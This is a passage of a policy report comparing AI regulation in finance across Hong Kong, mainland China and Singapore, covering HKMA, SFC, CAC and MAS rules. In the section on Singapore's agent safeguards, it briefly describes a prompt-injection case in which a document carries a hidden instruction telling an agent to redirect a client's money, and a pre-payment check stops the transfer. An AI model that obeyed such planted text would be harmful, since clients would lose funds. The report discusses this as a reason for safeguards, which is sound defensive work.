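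The rules for AI agents are less settled. On 2 November the HKMA's chief executive, Eddie Yue, announced a discussion paper on banks' use of agents, and an expert group to study the uses and how to govern them. At the same event the Financial Secretary, Paul Chan (陳茂波), said that financial institutions keep regulatory responsibility for tasks an agent carries out. The HKMA also launched Project SAGE, which EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026) describes as a study of agents in shopping, corporate treasury and payments between machines. The project will consider how to establish an agent's identity and what it is authorised to do.

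The discussion paper contains preliminary views and creates no obligations, according to Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable*, a response graduate student Kerry Thornhill sent to the HKMA in November. The HKMA's proposals include telling customers about agents, giving customers access to human help and review, keeping human oversight meaningful, and making an agent's actions traceable.

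Thornhill uses an invented loan application to show what human review can miss. An AI agent refuses the loan because it mistakes a customer's freelance income for transfers between the customer's own accounts. A reviewer can find that error in ordinary bank records and remove the reason for refusal. In a second version, the agent correctly applies a rule that excludes income from contracts with short notice periods. The customer accepts the facts but asks why the rule counts that income as zero. The reviewer cannot answer that by rechecking the calculation, and may have no authority over the rule. Thornhill proposes that the bank record who can explain the rule, who can change it and which objections remain open. Thornhill has not tested the proposal with a bank, but the distinction between the two cases matters because a right to human review is much less useful if the reviewer can only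 confirm that the agent followed instructions.

Lai (2026) reported in *Hong Kong regulatory approach seen as supportive for agentic AI* that the industry had welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could find model governance (the work of approving, testing and monitoring models) difficult. This concern is plausible because a large bank can employ specialists to test an agent, while a small one may depend on the supplier's assurances, even though the 2019 principles call for it to have its own expertise. The HKMA can accept simpler controls for simpler uses, but it has less room to do so when an agent can move customers' money, because the loss to a customer is the same whatever the size of the bank.

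### The SFC's circular on language models

The SFC's circular of November 2024 covers licensed firms that use generative AI language models in their regulated business. It applies whether a firm builds the model or buys it from someone else. The circular has four core principles:

1. Senior management is responsible for the firm's use of the model throughout its life, and needs suitably qualified staff to oversee it.
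2. The firm manages the risks of the model itself. It tests the model before use, monitors it afterwards and keeps records.
3. The firm protects the system against cyberattacks and protects the data that goes into it, including clients' personal data.
4. The firm checks its outside suppliers and prepares for a supplier's failure or a breach of its systems.

Firms can match these measures to the risk of each use. A tool that summarises internal documents needs fewer controls than one that advises clients. The SFC treats using AI to give clients investment recommendations, advice or research as high-risk.

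High-risk uses call for extra steps. The firm should validate the model and keep reviewing its performance. It should test whether the answers stay reliable when users word the same question differently. A client who asks "Is this fund safe?" should not get a materially different assessment from one who asks "Could I lose money on this fund?" A person should check the output for accuracy before it reaches the client. The firm should tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

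The circular is addressed to licensed corporations, which do not include banks. A bank that deals in securities or advises on them registers with the SFC, while the HKMA supervises that business day to day. The SFC's Code of Conduct applies to both registered banks and licensed firms, and requires them to ensure that any investment they recommend is suitable for the client. A bank's securities subsidiary with its own SFC licence falls directly under the circular. For the bank itself, the circular is a sensible benchmark for meeting the code.

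The circular suits chatbots better than agents. Checking an answer before the client sees it is a clear safeguard when the output is text. If an agent can place orders, the firm also needs to decide which of the agent's actions a person must approve.

### A chatbot that moves from accounts to investments

Consider a bank whose chatbot answers questions about customers' accounts and can also suggest investments. The expectations change as the conversation proceeds.

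| Step | PCPD | HKMA | SFC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank prepares the chatbot | Assess the risks; use no more personal data than necessary | Board accountability; validation; control of suppliers | Similar controls if a licensed firm provides the investment service |
| A customer opens the chat | Say that the bank uses AI | Explain its purpose and limitations; offer an opt-out where practicable | No investment service yet |
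| The customer asks why the balance fell | Keep account data accurate and secure | Give an accurate answer; keep a human in the loop in early deployment | No investment service yet |
| The chatbot suggests a fund | Check that the bank may use the data for this purpose | Treat the customer fairly; supervise the bank's securities business | Suitability under the code; human check under the circular |
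| The customer tells it to buy | Human control over high-stakes actions | Clear responsibility and human oversight under ART | The code's duties on handling clients' orders |

For the account question, a bank that tests the chatbot, protects the data and tells customers about the AI will meet most of what the PCPD and the HKMA expect. The HKMA expects more on accuracy. If the chatbot gives the wrong reason for a charge without revealing anyone's data, the PCPD may have little interest in the mistake, but the HKMA could treat it as a failure of the bank's controls.

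When a bank's chatbot suggests a fund, it may be using the customer's transaction records for a new purpose that needs consent, because the bank collected them to run the account. If the suggestion amounts to direct marketing, the PDPO's specific rules on notice and consent apply, and breaking them is itself an offence. The suggestion may also be an investment recommendation, which must suit the customer's finances, experience and tolerance for risk. A chatbot with access only to a current account lacks the information to judge whether it does.

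The three authorities also differ on human review. The PCPD ties it to the level of risk, and the HKMA's 2024 circular emphasises the early stages of deployment. The SFC wants a person to check high-risk output before a client receives it, however long the system has been running. A bank that follows the SFC's standard could have the chatbot pass the conversation to a member of staff registered to give investment advice when the customer asks what to buy. It could instead limit the chatbot to factual information about funds, such as "This fund charges 1% a year", but the chatbot could easily say something close to a recommendation, such as "customers with savings like yours often choose this fund".

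The HKMA mainly adds supervision of the whole conversation. The PCPD oversees the personal data, and the SFC's rules apply once the chatbot turns to investments. The HKMA can ask for the validation records, check how often staff corrected the chatbot and ask the directors why they approved it. It already examines banks on site for other purposes. In 2025 it examined their securities and investment-product businesses, along with consumer protection matters, according to *Banking Stability*, a chapter of its annual report.

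The HKMA can make a bank fix its controls, but it cannot order the bank to compensate a customer who loses money on an unsuitable fund. The customer would need to settle with the bank, use the city's financial dispute resolution scheme or go to court.

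## How Hong Kong compares with mainland China and Singapore

Mainland China has binding rules for generative AI services that companies offer to the public. Those rules do not automatically apply in Hong Kong, which has its own legal system. Singapore, a rival financial centre, takes an approach closer to Hong Kong's. It has no general AI statute, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator, relies on guidelines. The Singapore column below covers only finance.

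| | Hong Kong | Mainland China | Singapore (finance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Anyone who controls personal data; financial firms through their own regulators | Providers of generative AI to the mainland public; platforms that carry generated content | All financial institutions, for all forms of AI |
| Legal force | Guidance, backed by privacy and financial statutes | Binding rules | Guidelines, backed by MAS's supervisory powers |
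| Before launch | The firm assesses and tests the system itself | Security assessment and filing for services that could influence public opinion | The firm assesses and tests the system itself |
| On breach | Action if the conduct also breaks a statute or licensing standard | Orders to correct, suspension of the service, penalties under several statutes | Pressure from the supervisor; penalties if the conduct also breaks a law |
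| Agentic AI | PCPD guidance; the HKMA's ART framework and discussion paper | Generative AI rules where an agent produces content for the public; a 2026 standard | Covered by the guidelines; consultation on further guidance in 2027 |

### The mainland's rules for generative AI

The mainland has regulated AI mainly one type of service at a time. The central document is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued them with six other bodies in July 2023, and they took effect that August.

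The measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in the mainland. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there. They therefore cover a Shanghai bank's customer chatbot but not a tool that only helps its staff summarise contracts.

Providers must train their models on data from lawful sources, respect intellectual property and obtain consent for personal information where the law requires it. They must also protect what users type in and handle complaints. A provider that discovers illegal content must remove it, stop the model from generating more, correct the model and report the matter to the authorities.

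The provider, as a producer of online content, is also responsible for the model's output. That output must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion of state power, among other prohibitions. Hong Kong's own national security laws can apply to published material, but no rule there requires an AI provider to promote particular political values.

Some services face a further step before launch. Article 17 of the measures requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing if a service could shape public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators interpret this broadly, so the typical public chatbot goes through the following process:

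1. The provider tests its training data and the model's answers, either itself or with an outside assessor.
2. It submits the results to the CAC's provincial office, which can run its own tests before the national office considers the filing.
3. If the filing succeeds, the provider launches the service and shows users the model's name and filing number.

A company that builds a product on a model someone else has already filed can usually complete a simpler registration instead. By the end of 2024, 302 generative AI services had completed the full filing.

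A technical document from February 2024, since replaced by a national standard, called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and required at least 90% of sampled answers to be acceptable. The model also had to refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should not answer. It could refuse no more than 5% of questions that it should answer, a limit meant to discourage providers from making models refuse anything sensitive.

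In practice, mainland China's filing requirement works much like a licence, because regulators expect a generative model to pass the filing process before the public can use it. The 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which article 17 relies on, are less strict on paper and let a provider file within ten working days after a service starts. Hong Kong has no similar requirement. Under the DPO's framework, for example, an organisation's own senior staff approve high-risk projects.

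### Labels, penalties and newer rules

The mainland's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require two kinds of label on AI-generated content. People can see or hear explicit labels, such as a notice on an image or a spoken prompt in an audio clip. Implicit labels are data inside the file that identify the content as AI-generated and record who provided the service.

Suppose a travel company uses an AI service to make a video of a beach and posts it on a social media platform. The service adds a notice to the video and the hidden data to the file. When posting the video, the company must declare that it is AI-generated. The platform checks the file for the hidden data and, if it finds them, tells viewers that the video is AI-generated. If the data are missing but the platform detects other signs of AI, it marks the video as suspected AI content. Nobody may maliciously remove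 or forge a label.

If a user asks for a version without the visible notice, the service may supply it after making the user's labelling duties clear in the user agreement. The service must then keep a record for at least six months.

In Hong Kong, the DPO only recommends such labels. A company that posts the same video there without a label breaks no labelling law, but it could break other laws if the video deceives customers.

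Mainland regulators penalize breaches of the generative AI measures under existing statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Where those statutes provide no penalty, regulators can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, the Cyberspace Administration of China reported action against more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents. That count shows how active the regulator is but gives little indication of how serious the violations were.

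Mainland China's amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It added an article on AI that commits the state to supporting research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical standards, and strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article is mostly a statement of policy and does not create another filing procedure. Other amendments raised the law's fines, which now reach RMB 10 million for the most serious security failures.

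Mainland banks must also follow data security rules issued in December 2024 by the National Financial Regulatory Administration, which supervises banks and insurers. Under these rules, a bank that uses AI must explain how data affect the system's decisions, monitor the results and have an alternative ready in case it has to withdraw the system. These duties closely resemble the HKMA's 2019 principles on explainability, monitoring and contingency planning, but on the mainland they are binding regulation.

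### When mainland rules reach a Hong Kong firm

Under article 18 of the Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitutional document, national laws do not apply in the city unless they are listed in Annex III. The annex can include only laws on defence, foreign affairs and other matters outside Hong Kong's autonomy. To apply a listed law, Hong Kong must promulgate it or pass its own legislation. None of the mainland's AI rules is in Annex III. By their own terms, the generative AI measures also apply only to services for the public in the mainland.

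The measures still apply to a Hong Kong company if it serves that public. A Hong Kong insurer that launches a chatbot for customers in Guangzhou must comply with the content rules and probably complete the filing. It would normally file through a mainland company, because a provincial office handles the filings. The CAC can have non-compliant services from outside the mainland blocked.

The mainland's Personal Information Protection Law can also apply to the insurer directly. It covers companies outside the mainland that handle the information of people there in order to offer them products or services, or to analyse their behaviour. Such a company must set up an office or appoint a representative in the mainland. Serious violations can bring a fine of up to RMB 50 million or 5% of the previous year's turnover.

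Other cases are less clear, such as when a Guangzhou resident opens an account at a Hong Kong branch and later uses the bank's chatbot at home. The bank has a user in the mainland, but it may not be offering the service to the mainland public. That is harder to argue if the bank advertises the chatbot there or designs it for mainland residents. A cautious bank would take mainland legal advice before doing either.

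### Singapore's guidelines for financial firms

MAS issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, according to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026). They therefore cover lenders that have used the same statistical learning model for years as well as those that have just bought a chatbot.

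Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) lists four main expectations. The first is oversight with clear accountability, in which the board and senior management decide how much AI risk the firm will accept and set the policies and procedures for managing it.

The second is that firms identify, assess and manage risks throughout a system's life. MAS's November 2025 draft proposed that firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess each one by its potential impact, its complexity and how heavily the firm relies on it. It also proposed controls on data, fairness, explainability, human oversight, testing, monitoring and later changes to the system. A bank using AI to score loan applicants would have to consider the risks when it chose the data, before launch, and whenever it changed the model.

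Third, firms must manage the risks of third-party AI. They remain accountable for AI in the services they deliver even when a third party developed, operates or provides it, according to CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). If a supplier's model wrongly rejects a group of borrowers, the bank cannot pass responsibility to the supplier.

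The fourth expectation is proportionality, which means that firms match their controls to their risks. *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (Sanganeria, 2026), an article on the draft, describes basic policies for firms that make only light use of AI. The draft also allowed a local firm to use its foreign parent's framework, which matters in Singapore because many financial firms there are branches or subsidiaries of international groups.

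Firms have until 7 October 2027 to prepare for the parts on oversight and risk management systems, according to Digital Policy Alert's policy timeline, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The parts on life cycle controls and on the firm's capability to manage AI start a year later, on 7 October 2028. This order is sensible because a firm needs to know what AI it has, and who is responsible for it, before it can apply detailed controls, but it leaves some of the most practical safeguards until last.

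MAS has also published supporting material. Rajah & Tann's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a toolkit from March 2026 with a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice and case studies from financial firms. A consortium of 24 organisations helped produce the toolkit. The Association of Banks in Singapore published a separate handbook on safeguards for generative AI a few days later.

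### Singapore's work on AI agents

The guidelines already cover AI agents, but MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful. In July 2026, MAS and financial firms set out a framework for AI agents in a white paper on runtime safeguards, which are checks that operate while an agent is working. The framework is part of BuildFin.ai, a MAS programme for the responsible development and use of AI in finance, according to *MAS partners finance industry players to develop safeguards for AI agents* (Lim, 2026).

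CNA's *MAS proposes framework on safeguards for AI agents in financial services* (2026) reports that agents in areas such as wealth management could face more safety checks before carrying out a task. Testing before launch cannot cover every sequence of actions an agent might take. For example, an agent might pass every test and then receive a document with a hidden instruction to send a client's money elsewhere. A check just before payment could compare the transfer with the client's actual instructions and stop it.

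Such a check works only if the bank knows whose agent it is dealing with and what the agent is allowed to do. In November MAS announced that it would develop a "Know Your Agent" protocol to help financial institutions establish an agent's identity, authority and mandate (Tan, 2026, *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds*). Chia Der Jiun, the head of MAS, said that many institutions had not yet set terms or channels for agents to use their services.

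The protocol fits a wider government programme. Gan Kim Yong, deputy prime minister and chairman of MAS, named safe transactions by agents as one of three national AI missions for finance, alongside preventing financial crime and financing smaller businesses (*Ministerial Keynote by Mr Gan Kim Yong*, 2026).

The HKMA is working on the same problem in Hong Kong through Project SAGE. Neither regulator has settled the rules for AI agents that move money, so it is too early to call either one stricter on this point.

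### Whether Singapore is stricter

The HKMA's circulars on AI and MAS's AI guidelines have similar legal force, although Singapore can look stricter because MAS has issued a single set of guidelines with deadlines. MAS chose not to issue a notice, which would have been binding. Failing to follow MAS guidelines is not in itself an offence, though MAS can take it into account when it assesses a firm's risk. The HKMA's circulars work in much the same way.

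Hong Kong's AI guidance differs from Singapore's in coverage, though mostly for firms other than banks. The HKMA's 2019 principles cover all banks and AI in general. The SFC's 2024 circular covers only generative AI language models, so a fund manager using an older type of model to select shares has to rely on the SFC's general rules. Hong Kong's Insurance Authority had promised AI guidelines for 2026, whereas MAS has already published what it will expect of insurers in Singapore.

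ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asian securities and financial firms, told MAS that the scope of its draft guidelines was too broad. The association's members have an interest in narrower rules, but the concern has some merit. Many ordinary programs now include some AI, and listing them all could take time away from the few that might cause serious harm. MAS still applied the final guidelines to all forms of AI, so it is relying on proportionality to keep firms from spending too much time on low-risk programs.

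Singapore also gives firms more complete guidance on managing AI. Linklaters' *MAS Consults on New AI Risk Management Guidelines for Financial Institutions* found the draft guidelines generally less prescriptive than the EU's AI Act, but detailed enough that firms would probably need major compliance work. A Hong Kong bank has to piece together comparable expectations from several circulars, the sandbox report and ART. But Hong Kong can be more exact about particular uses. For example, the SFC's instruction to have a human check high-risk output is clearer than a general expectation of human oversight.

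The contrast is even weaker because Hong Kong's circulars apply now, while no part of the new MAS guidelines takes effect until October 2027. Until then, Singapore's financial firms still have the principles on fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency that MAS published in 2018, a year before the HKMA's first AI principles. The new guidelines complement those principles.

How closely each regulator supervises AI is hardest to compare, because most supervision is private. In 2024, MAS reviewed how selected banks managed the risks of AI models and published what it learned. The HKMA has asked banks to study particular uses of AI and observes other uses in its sandbox. Both regulators are also working with their local banking associations on cyber threats that involve AI. None of this shows which regulator is quicker to challenge a bank with a poor system. MAS may have an advantage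 because its guidelines come with deadlines, so its examiners will be able to ask from a known date whether a firm has met each part.

*Hong Kong and Singapore step up AI push in financial services* (Cheng, 2026) describes the two centres as advancing their regulatory frameworks together. For banks, that is the better description. However, Singapore's approach is more unified than Hong Kong's and will probably require more of insurers and fund managers once it takes full effect.

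The clearest difference in penalties is in privacy law. Singapore's privacy regulator can fine a large organisation up to 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore. Hong Kong's privacy regulator, the PCPD, usually has to order an organisation to correct a breach before it can be fined, and the fine for disobeying the order is far smaller. A bank whose chatbot leaks customers' records therefore faces a much larger potential fine in Singapore, whatever the AI guidelines in either city require.

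Singapore may also go further outside finance. The day before MAS issued its guidelines, CNA's *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses* (2026) reported that the government was considering more protections as systems became more autonomous. Hong Kong's review of its laws is at a similar stage, so either city could act first.

### Whether Hong Kong is converging with the mainland

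Hong Kong's policy language has moved closer to the mainland's. The PCPD presented its 2024 model framework as support for the Chinese central government's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The PCPD's guidance on AI agents draws on a mainland standard, and the DPO's recommended labels for generated content resemble those the mainland requires.

A company that follows the PCPD's security checklist for agents may find it easier to meet the mainland standard too, and engineers in both places may eventually build systems in the same way. But the checklist is still guidance, and a Hong Kong regulator can borrow from a mainland standard without making it law.

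Hong Kong also borrows from elsewhere. The DPO, for example, uses EU-style risk tiers. Regulators facing similar problems can also arrive at similar wording independently. The HKMA told banks to plan for AI failures five years before the mainland's financial regulator included such a duty in its data security rules, so that similarity is poor evidence that Hong Kong follows the mainland.

Legal duties have converged much less. Hong Kong does not require developers to file their models with the government, pass an official content test or label their output. The government has not committed to a labelling law. A law against deepfake fraud or pornography would be weak evidence of convergence, because many countries with very different systems punish the same conduct. A requirement to file public chatbots with the government before launch would be far stronger evidence.

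Data transfers are a partial exception. In December 2023 the mainland and Hong Kong authorities jointly introduced a standard contract for moving personal information between Hong Kong and nearby mainland cities in the Greater Bay Area. Companies that sign it take on enforceable duties. An AI developer could use the contract to bring customer records from Shenzhen to Hong Kong and train a model on them. But companies choose whether to sign, and the contract governs the transfer of the records. Signing it does not bring the model under the mainland's AI rules unless the developer offers the model to the public there.
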